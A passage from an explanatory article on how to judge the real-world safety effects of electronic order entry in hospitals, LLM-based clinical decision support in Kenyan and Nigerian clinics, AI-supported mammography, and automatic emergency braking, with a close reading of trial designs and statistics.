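Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality"*, praised the Pittsburgh team's courage in publishing and warned that such failures were common elsewhere. They too drew attention to organisation and workflow. Morgan (2007), in *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?*, was surprised that the hospital had introduced the whole system in six days and had trained its staff three months earlier.

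The study can't separate the effects of the software from those of the rollout, as its critics said, but some of the "policy changes" came with the software. The hospital could have chosen not to move the drugs, but doctors could not order in advance because the system had no record of the child yet. Stanford had a similar problem five years later with software from the same company, Cerner. In *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010), Longhurst said that staff could not register premature, critically ill babies fast enough, so the hospital kept those babies' orders on paper for six months. Any hospital that buys such a system will have this problem unless it finds a way round it, so the net safety effect should include it.

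Seattle had the benefit of Pittsburgh's experience because leaders from the two hospitals met before Seattle's launch, according to AHRQ's summary of Del Beccaro and colleagues. Seattle used order sets, which are ready-made lists of the orders a typical patient needs, and kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency. It also told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. The comparison suggests that the harm in Pittsburgh was avoidable, but it doesn't show which safeguard mattered most.

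In Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues' *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (2006), seven experts reviewed the two studies and judged them "almost non-comparable". Both the rollouts and the patients differed. Only 57 percent of the Pittsburgh children needed intensive care, while all the children in the Seattle study were receiving it.

### What else changed at Stanford

None of the three studies isolates the effect of the software, and the favourable result from Stanford has as many other possible explanations as the unfavourable one from Pittsburgh. Longhurst said in the Stanford hospital's announcement that it had also changed its intensive care staffing, started a nurse training programme and introduced rapid response teams, which staff can call to a child who is getting worse.

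The hospital had already credited its rapid response teams with saving lives. Sharek, Parast and colleagues (2007) studied the teams in *Effect of a rapid response team on hospital-wide mortality and code rates*, another before-and-after study. HealthDay's *Rapid Response Teams Can Save Hospitalized Kids* reports that monthly mortality fell 18 percent after the teams began work in September 2005, and that the researchers estimated the teams saved 33 lives in 19 months.

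If the teams' effect was real and lasted, it would also make the software appear to reduce deaths, even if the software did nothing. With the death rate before September 2005 set at 100, the rate would have been 100 for the first 56 months of the ordering study and 82 for the next 26, an average of 94. After the hospital switched on the software, the rate would still have been 82, which is 13 percent below that average.

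The unadjusted fall was 29 percent, so the teams are unlikely to account for all of it. The Stanford Daily's *Computerized system may reduce hospital mortality* reports that the analysis showed two significant declines, one after the teams arrived and another after the software was introduced. The second decline also coincided with any other improvements the hospital was making at the time.

HealthExec's *Study: CPOE may lower mortality rates* reports that patients in the two periods also differed significantly in age, ethnicity and severity of illness, and that stays were longer after the switch. The researchers compared actual deaths with the number expected from the records of 42 similar hospitals. This helps to rule out a general improvement in children's medicine, but not an improvement that happened only at Stanford. The sickest premature babies stayed on paper for six of the 18 months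 in the "after" period, so the hospital had not fully switched during that time.

Larger studies reduce the role of chance but do not solve these problems. *Impact of computerized provider order entry (CPOE) on length of stay* (Lyons, Sward and colleagues, 2016) compared 49,683 admissions before a switch with 54,470 after it. It adjusted for 17 possible confounders and found lower mortality after the switch. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome*, a before-and-after study of critically ill adults, found no difference in hospital deaths (adjusted odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.8 to 1.3).

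### Fewer drug injuries and more deaths

The evidence that these systems prevent drug injuries is stronger than the evidence about deaths. Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled studies that compared electronic with paper ordering in hospitals. Across 16 studies, medication errors were 54 percent less common with electronic ordering (interval 40 to 65 percent). In the six studies that also counted injuries caused by such errors, the injuries were 53 percent less common (interval 29 to 69 percent).

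Thirteen of the 16 studies were before-and-after comparisons, so pooling them does not remove a bias they share. The results ranged from an 84 percent fall in errors to a doubling. Hospitals that started with more errors tended to improve more, perhaps because they had more to fix. But a hospital that installs software after an unusually bad period would probably have improved anyway.

Errors went up while injuries went down in two of the studies. Nuckols and colleagues suggest that the software may have replaced dangerous errors with milder ones, such as duplicate orders, or made errors easier to find.

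The opposite may have happened in Pittsburgh, with fewer drug injuries but more deaths. The Hospitalist mentions an earlier study at the same hospital that found a significant drop in harmful drug events after the switch, from 0.05 to 0.03 per 1,000 doses, or one fewer for every 50,000 doses.

The two findings are compatible because they cover different failures. A drug that arrives too late can kill a child even if the drug and dose are correct. Nuckols and colleagues left out drugs given at the wrong time where studies reported them separately, because such errors are usually less dangerous. That is reasonable for most patients, since an antibiotic or a blood pressure pill given an hour late rarely does much harm. But their error count therefore largely omits the failure that Pittsburgh's doctors suspected. Nuckols and colleagues also excluded studies of children.

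Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's new software prevents 50 drug injuries a year, one of them fatal, but delays treatment, killing four transferred children. Deaths rise by three overall. A study of prescribing would correctly report fewer drug injuries but miss the four deaths that a study of transferred children would find.

Speed may also explain the better result at Stanford. In Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), Longhurst said that the hospital saw no significant change in harm from drugs, which was already rare there. But urgent orders reached patients sooner. The hospital announced a 20 percent improvement for urgent drugs. If the software affected deaths at either hospital, it may have done so mainly by changing how long children waited, though most hospitals bought it for other reasons.

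### Time series and staggered rollouts

An *interrupted time series* uses the same records as a before-and-after study but keeps each month separate, so that researchers can see where the trend was heading before the switch. A simple version fits this line to the monthly death rates:

death rate = a + b × months since the study began + c × (1 after the switch, 0 before) + d × months since the switch

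Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the existing trend, *c* is the sudden jump at the switch, and *d* is any change in the trend afterwards. For the hospital with useless software and steadily falling deaths, *c* and *d* would both be zero, and *b* would account for the entire apparent 16 percent improvement.

The method could also distinguish a temporary problem from a lasting one. Longhurst said in the same interview that Pittsburgh's increase came entirely from the first three months. A time series would show that as a jump followed by a fall. But Pittsburgh had about three deaths a month before the switch. At that rate, a single month can have none or seven by chance, so five months of follow-up were too few to establish a new trend.

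A time series also can't separate the effects of changes that happen at the same time. Researchers need a *staggered rollout* for that, in which wards or hospitals switch at different times. During the rollout, some are on paper while others are on the computer, so a bad flu season affects both groups. If deaths fall from 10 to 8 per 1,000 where staff have switched and from 10 to 9 where they have not, the estimated effect of the switch is a fall of 1 per 1,000, because deaths also fell by 1 without it. Only one of the 16 studies in the meta-analysis made this kind of comparison.

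Staggering the introduction of electronic prescribing works better between hospitals than between wards, because wards share doctors and a pharmacy, so a change on one can affect another. But if every hospital centralised its pharmacy on the day it switched, the study would measure the combined effect of both changes. To separate the effects, some hospitals would have to centralise their pharmacies months before the software arrived, and others would have to leave theirs as they were.

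Randomising the order of the switches would turn the rollout into a trial. Morgan wrote that some had considered randomised trials of electronic ordering unethical because the evidence in its favour looked so strong. After the Pittsburgh study, he thought hospitals should reconsider.

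## Randomised trials of decision support in live care

Random assignment deals with the confounding that undermined the hospital studies. If a coin toss decides which clinicians get the software, other influences on patients, including those nobody recorded, should differ between the two groups only by chance.

A randomised trial can also mislead if it includes too few deaths or injuries to detect a change in them, or if it ends before the harm appears. A patient whose doctor overlooks high blood pressure, for example, will probably feel fine two weeks later. Clinicians who have the software may also pass on what they learn from it to colleagues who don't have it. This *spillover* makes the groups more alike, so the trial will tend to underestimate the software's effect.

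### Why trials randomise clinicians

Researchers testing software that advises clinicians tend to give it to some clinicians and not to others, and to count each patient in their clinician's group. Assigning each patient at random, as drug trials usually do, works badly for this kind of software. If it reminds a doctor on Monday to check a patient's kidney function before prescribing a painkiller, she may remember to do the same on Tuesday for a patient in the group without the software. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, reviewed 129 controlled trials and found that 113 had assigned clinicians or groups of clinicians rather than patients.

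Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so a thousand patients who see ten doctors provide less information about the software than a thousand who each see a different one. With ten doctors, one careless doctor can affect a hundred patients. Analyses that ignore this similarity usually produce intervals that are too narrow, a mistake Kwan and colleagues found in 18 of the 113 trials.

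### Small gains in the earlier trials

The software in these trials ranged from pop-up allergy warnings to tools that calculate a patient's risk. Across the 122 trials with usable data, covering 1.2 million patients, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39 percent of patients received that care, so the software would have raised the figure to about 45 percent.

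Only 30 trials reported a yes-or-no clinical result, such as whether patients reached a blood pressure target or had a blood clot in the lung. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. Some of these results measure health only indirectly. For example, reaching a blood pressure target matters mainly because blood pressure predicts strokes and heart attacks.

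Improvements in recommended care varied widely, with a quarter of the trials reporting gains of 10 to 62 percentage points. Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of this variation. Systems that made clinicians give a reason for rejecting the advice achieved gains 4.8 points larger. Another possible factor is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many warnings that they stop reading them. Only 19 of the 129 trials mentioned alert fatigue in their design.

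### A language model that checks notes in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the officers' typed notes with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

In the first version, officers had to press a button to ask for advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 2024 in which officers had done so. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses, most often an unsuitable drug, and officers appeared to adopt that advice, fully or partly, in 67 cases. But the physicians also had safety concerns about 547 of the officers' original notes, and the tool's advice reduced or removed the risk in 118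 of them.

The review is unusual because it counted both the risks the tool added and the risks it removed. The tool removed 118 risks and added 67, so the two would balance if the added risks were, on average, about 1.8 times as serious as those removed. The physicians graded the two kinds of risk on different scales, so their ratings do not show whether the added risks outweighed those removed. Follow-up found no patients whom the harmful advice had hurt.

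The next version ran automatically, using OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Officers had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore the advice.

Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares visits to clinicians with and without the tool, using 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover the visits from March onwards.

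| Type of error | Reduction with the tool (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent.

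The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. For treatment errors, their agreement scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to obscure a real difference rather than create a false one, so a bias shared by the raters would be a bigger problem. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Physicians who see only the notes may mistake a fuller record for better care.

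Korom and colleagues gave the same rating task to another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. Its ratings showed a 21.5 percent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 percent in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that suit a language model.

OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Penda also ran a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool, with coaching and reports that showed them how they ranked against colleagues. In the first month, before this campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 percent (from an 11 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase). The main results therefore measure the combined effect of the tool and the campaign.

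Clinicians with the tool also learned to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check was red fell from 45 to 35 percent. Among colleagues for whom the tool ran silently in the background, the share stayed between 45 and 50 percent. If Penda had randomised patients instead of clinicians, clinicians would have applied what they learned to patients in the control group.

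Better notes did not clearly improve patients' health. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8 percent of the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39 percent of patients answered.

Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who received drugs that raters judged unsuitable were less likely to do so than those who received only suitable ones (7.9 against 12.3 percent), perhaps because they were satisfied to get the drugs they wanted. A measure of what happens to patients can therefore also give bad care a better score.

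### The trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nearly the same tool reduced treatment failures. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 of them to use the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. PATH, the health non-profit that sponsored the trial, had announced beforehand which main outcomes it would measure, in *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025). This made it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

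Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a life-threatening event. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged each reported event. Neither group knew which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). Without adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.08, meaning the odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The best estimate is that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase.

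News reports used different figures. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw figures of 2.2 and 2.0 percent, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23 percent decrease. Both say the difference was not statistically significant, but a reader of the first would think failures had risen slightly, and a reader of the second would think they had fallen.

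### Why adjustment reversed the result

The two groups had similar numbers of patients overall but not at each clinic. At the Pipeline clinic, officers without the tool saw 585 patients and officers with it saw 90. At Kawangware the numbers were 24 and 329. Randomisation balances the groups on average over many trials, but in a single trial with 103 officers spread across 16 clinics, chance can easily put most of one clinic's busy officers in the same group.

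This matters if treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, perhaps because their patients are sicker. In the invented example below, the tool reduces failures by a fifth at both clinics.

| | Patients without the tool | Failures | Patients with the tool | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 2,000 | 16 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 2,000 | 100 (5.0%) | 3,000 | 120 (4.0%) |
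| Total | 5,000 | 130 (2.6%) | 5,000 | 136 (2.7%) |

The tool looks slightly harmful in the totals because most patients in the tool group attended Clinic B, where failures are common whoever provides the care. If each group had 2,500 patients at each clinic, the failure rates would be 3.0 percent without the tool and 2.4 percent with it.

The adjustment in the Kenyan trial works similarly, giving most weight to comparisons between officers at the same clinic. It also allows for some officers having more failures than others, so that one busy officer with a bad record does not dominate the result. Either correction could have reversed the direction of the result.

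The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the raw one partly reflects where the patients went. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which tends to make the estimates similar.

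### What the tool improved and what it may have worsened

Physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 of the visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan and 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the notes. epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026), a summary for doctors, describes officers with the tool as about 70 percent more likely to do these things well, but a 70 percent increase in the odds is a smaller increase in likelihood. If 60 percent of treatment plans were good without the tool, odds 1.71 times as high would mean that 72 percent were good with it, making a good plan only 20 percent more likely.

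The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red-alert outputs. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate. The last two groups make up 4.2 percent of the outputs reviewed. Red alerts were the tool's most serious warnings, so this figure may not apply to its yellow alerts or to visits where it showed green and missed a problem.

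Officers fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Since the physicians considered most of the advice sound, much of the potential benefit was probably lost when officers disregarded it. But requiring officers to obey red alerts would also have put the unsafe advice into practice.

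Officers with the tool identified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes than officers without it (50 percent against 54 percent; odds ratio 0.88, interval 0.78 to 0.98). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool helped officers recognise that some of these patients already had the disease and so no longer counted as at risk. The reported diagnoses offer little support for this, since 33 patients were diagnosed without the tool and 32 with it, but these counts may leave out people who already had a diagnosis.

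The result could also be due to chance. The trial examined more than a dozen secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one misleading result would be unsurprising. The practical effect was probably small anyway, because officers tested only about 5 or 6 percent of the patients they identified as at risk.

The trial found no clear difference in how well officers managed prescribing, blood pressure and child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

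The most serious outcomes were too rare to compare. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it went to hospital or died. The interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might have cut these events by more than half or nearly doubled them. Independent reviewers linked none of the events to the tool. The paper's summary describes the tool as safe, but its discussion states that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

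### What the trial could not detect

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent. Few interventions in primary care could achieve that. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, pointed out in the University of Birmingham's announcement that many patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves. Even much better decisions may therefore change these patients' health very little.

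After the trial's safety board first met, two outside academics calculated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths. The sponsors decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, put the number at about 139,000 in his interview with Michigan Public. A trial that large could easily still be running after the model it was testing had been replaced.

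The 14-day follow-up will also have missed some benefits and harms. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She said the boy would have gone home without the alert. The trial counts a missed diagnosis as a treatment failure only if somebody discovers it within the follow-up period, and a baby with an undetected heart defect might have seemed to recover from his cold.

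Spillover may have hidden some of the effect too. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could discuss their cases. In the earlier study, one clinician had described "a ripple effect on non users of AI". The trial also began four days after that study ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent 11 weeks using the tool. If they remembered what they had learned from it, the control group performed better than officers who had never used the tool would have.

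### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

A Swedish trial called MASAI came closer to measuring an outcome. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, and marked suspicious areas. Randomising patients makes more sense here than in the Kenyan clinics, because radiologists learn little from a mark on one woman's mammogram that would help them read the next.

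*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results of the MASAI trial. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening (ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, whereas the older mammography software had increased false alarms without a clear gain in cancers found.

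The number of cancers found is still a process measure. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause trouble, and finding those (*overdiagnosis*) leads only to unnecessary treatment. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

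This was a *non-inferiority* trial, so it had to show that AI did not raise interval cancers by more than a chosen margin, here 20 percent. The confidence interval excludes rises above 18 percent, so the trial succeeded, and radiologists had much less work. It did not show that interval cancers fell. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

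At face value, AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but prevented only 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have appeared later, and finding those early may save lives, but others may be overdiagnosed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and considers this a sign of benefit. That is plausible, but even an invasive cancer can grow too slowly to cause harm, and as Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

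Gommers and colleagues also reported that sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. This rise does not show whether the extra cancers were harmless, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. If all 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 percent.

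### When better process measures predict better outcomes

In the first Penda study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only 2 percent of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure. Most of the errors evidently caused no harm that showed up within two weeks.

If treatment errors caused all of the failures, and the tool prevented dangerous and harmless errors in equal proportion, a 13 percent fall in errors would prevent 13 percent of failures, or about 2.5 per 1,000 patients. The trial was designed to detect a fall of 10 per 1,000, so it could have missed the benefit even if the earlier study's findings were all correct.

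The tool could do better than this if it mainly prevented the dangerous errors, and there is some evidence that it did. In the first study, diagnostic errors fell by 32 percent in visits where the tool raised a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 16 percent in all visits. The trial's best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 is also consistent with this, but it is so imprecise that it is only weak evidence.

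Process measures are most useful when other research has linked the process to health. Kwan and colleagues give the example of vaccination, where even a small increase is worthwhile across a population. If a reminder gets more people vaccinated, there is little need for another trial to show that fewer of them fall ill. The link to health is much weaker for more complete notes or longer lists of possible diagnoses.

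The measure also has to cover the failures the tool adds. MASAI's researchers counted false alarms as well as detected cancers, so the trial could have shown whether both had risen together.

Finally, it matters whether the people rating care can see what the clinician missed. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients separately, so the workers' plans never affected anyone's care. The physician later rated both versions of each plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

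The health workers found the feedback helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised versions. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases of these conditions they would have detected.

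The clinic physicians' plans are an imperfect standard, since two good doctors may treat the same patient differently. But the laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, match the clinic physicians' assessments rather than the academic physicians'. A language model given only the notes lacks the same information as a reviewer given only the notes. If the health worker never asked about a symptom, the model can make the plan more consistent with the notes while the diagnosis remains wrong.

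Abaluck and colleagues tested this by giving the model the symptoms that physicians had recorded. Its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physicians'.

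## Comparing vehicles with and without driver assistance

Car buyers choose their own cars, so most evidence on driver assistance comes from comparing cars that have a feature with similar cars that lack it, rather than from randomised trials. Police reports provide the crash data, and manufacturers can look up which features each car left the factory with. But crash databases don't show how far each car was driven, so researchers have to estimate exposure to crash risk another way.

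### Estimating exposure from crashes

Most of these comparisons use quasi-induced exposure, as Kahane and Dang did for antilock brakes. Automatic emergency braking detects a likely collision with the vehicle ahead and brakes if the driver does not. It should reduce how often a car hits the one in front. It should have little effect on how often other drivers hit that car from behind, which depends mostly on those drivers and on how much time the car spends in traffic.

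A "striking" car runs into the vehicle in front, and a "struck" car has another vehicle run into it from behind. Researchers divide striking crashes by struck crashes, once for cars with the feature and once for cars without it. Dividing the ratio for equipped cars by the ratio for the others gives an odds ratio, which they subtract from 1:

estimated reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the feature) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without it)

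The numbers below are invented.

| | Striking | Struck | Total | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without emergency braking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | |
| Cars with it, if struck crashes stay the same | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 50% |
| Cars with it, if struck crashes rise | 500 | 1,100 | 1,600 | 55% |

Mileage cancels out of the estimate. If the equipped cars had been driven half as far, they would have had about 250 striking crashes and 500 struck crashes, and the estimate would still be 50 percent.

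But suppose that sudden automatic braking raises the number of struck crashes to 1,100, much as Evans estimated that antilock brakes raise it on wet roads. The estimated reduction then rises to 55 percent, so the feature looks better even though the equipped cars are in 1,600 crashes instead of 1,500.

The method also doesn't correct for how well people drive, only for how much. A driver who tailgates will run into other cars more often than they run into her, whatever features her car has. If careful people are more likely to buy cars with emergency braking, the feature will therefore look more effective than it is. To reduce this bias, researchers use a statistical model to compare drivers of similar age, in similar cars and conditions, as far as the records allow.

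### The largest comparison

In the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses it. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* states that 13 carmakers have contributed data and that the US Department of Transportation pays for the work. All participants must agree before the partnership acts, so in principle one carmaker could block an analysis. The partnership also publishes only pooled results, so one manufacturer's poor system can go unnoticed in the average.

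PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers and 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Vehicles with emergency braking were the striking vehicle in 115,248 crashes and the struck vehicle in 364,432. For vehicles without it, the counts were 467,649 and 618,350. The ratio of striking to struck crashes was therefore 58 percent lower for vehicles with emergency braking. After adjustment for driver, vehicle, road and weather, the reduction was 49 percent, with an interval from 48 to 50.

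The adjustment matters partly because of young drivers. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that drivers under 25 were in 24 percent of striking crashes but 12 percent of struck crashes. They were also less likely than older drivers to have emergency braking. Some of the raw 58 percent therefore came from differences in driver age.

The newest cars were also hard to evaluate, because nearly all of them had emergency braking, which left few cars to compare them with, and because new cars tend to have fewer crashes anyway. PARTS assumed that the trend across model years 2015 to 2019 had continued and subtracted it from the estimates for later models. It then estimated that emergency braking prevented 46 percent of striking crashes in models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent in models from 2021 to 2023. The improvement is plausible, but its size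 depends on whether the earlier trend did continue.

The 49 percent figure is higher than most earlier ones. *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies*, a review, gives 27 to 46 percent for studies of real crashes and 40 to 72 percent for simulations. PARTS found that emergency braking prevented fewer crashes in vehicle models that had failed NHTSA's braking tests, so track tests have some predictive value.

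### Results by severity

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) repeated the comparison for crashes of different severity, as judged by police. The table shows the reduction in the crashes that each feature should prevent, with 95 percent intervals.

| Feature and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious injury or death |
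|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking: running into the vehicle in front | 49% (49% to 50%) | 55% (54% to 57%) | 42% (36% to 47%) |
| Pedestrian braking: hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 9% (4% to 13%) | 8% (2% to 13%) | 10% (2% to 18%) |
| Lane keeping: running off the road | 5% (3% to 7%) | 9% (5% to 13%) | Not significant |
| Lane keeping and lane centring: running off the road | 4% (1% to 7%) | 11% (5% to 16%) | 12% (1% to 21%) |

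Lane keeping nudges a car back when it drifts, while lane centring steers continuously. The pedestrian figure for "all crashes" excludes crashes in which nobody was hurt, because many of these are never reported to the police.

Emergency braking reduces crashes with moderate injuries more than crashes in general, but it reduces the most serious crashes less. Crashes in the "moderate or worse" category fell by 55 percent. About nine in ten of these involved only suspected minor injuries, and those fell by 57 percent, while the most serious crashes fell by 42 percent. NHTSA's summary of the research includes the 55 percent figure but not the 42 percent one. PARTS suggests that the most serious crashes often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not built to handle.

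PARTS tried to estimate the effect on deaths separately, but its data included too few fatal crashes for a stable result. Its estimate is therefore most precise for the least severe crashes, which count least towards the net safety effect.

The effect on moderate or worse injuries also rose with newer models, from 49 to 58.5 percent, but the PARTS report calls that increase statistically significant in one place and not significant in another.

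Each of these figures is a reduction in only some types of crash. Of the 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles that PARTS could match to manufacturers' records, about 5.6 million were in crashes it left out, such as those at turns or involving more than two vehicles. If a feature made any of those crashes more common, the comparison would not show it.

### Older drivers, curves and snow

The 2026 PARTS analysis looked for conditions in which emergency braking works less well by comparing the share of striking vehicles that had the feature with the share of struck vehicles that had it. The last column below gives a rough estimate, based on those shares, of the reduction in each condition. These estimates are unadjusted, so the right comparison is with the raw overall figure of 58 percent.

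| | Striking vehicles with emergency braking | Struck vehicles with emergency braking | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers under 25 | 17.8% | 34.3% | 59% |
| Drivers 75 and over | 31.5% | 44.5% | 43% |
| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Curve | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |
| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |

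The counts suggest that the feature still prevents some striking crashes on winter roads, but less than half as large a share as on dry roads. PARTS describes equipped vehicles as "overrepresented" in these winter crashes, which need not mean that the feature causes them. Tyres with little grip cannot stop a car quickly, however early the brakes come on, and snow may also interfere with the sensors. PARTS cautions that part of the pattern may be due to regional differences in how many cars have the feature.

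The adjusted figures also showed a weaker result for older drivers. The 2025 study estimated a 52 percent reduction for drivers under 25 and 35 percent for those 75 and over. PARTS suggests that older drivers may more often meet situations the system handles badly, such as another car changing lanes into their path, but did not test this.

Vehicles with pedestrian braking made up 29 percent of those that hit people aged 15 to 19, compared with 24 percent of those that hit adults under 65. PARTS could not explain the difference. Teenagers may step out more suddenly, but this comparison has no control group, because crashes in which the car was struck involve no pedestrian whose age could be compared.

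### Whether automatic braking causes crashes from behind

Front crash prevention might cause crashes in which the equipped car is hit from behind, but early research could not have found an increase in such crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* excluded crashes in which the cars under study were only hit from behind, because the feature wouldn't prevent them.

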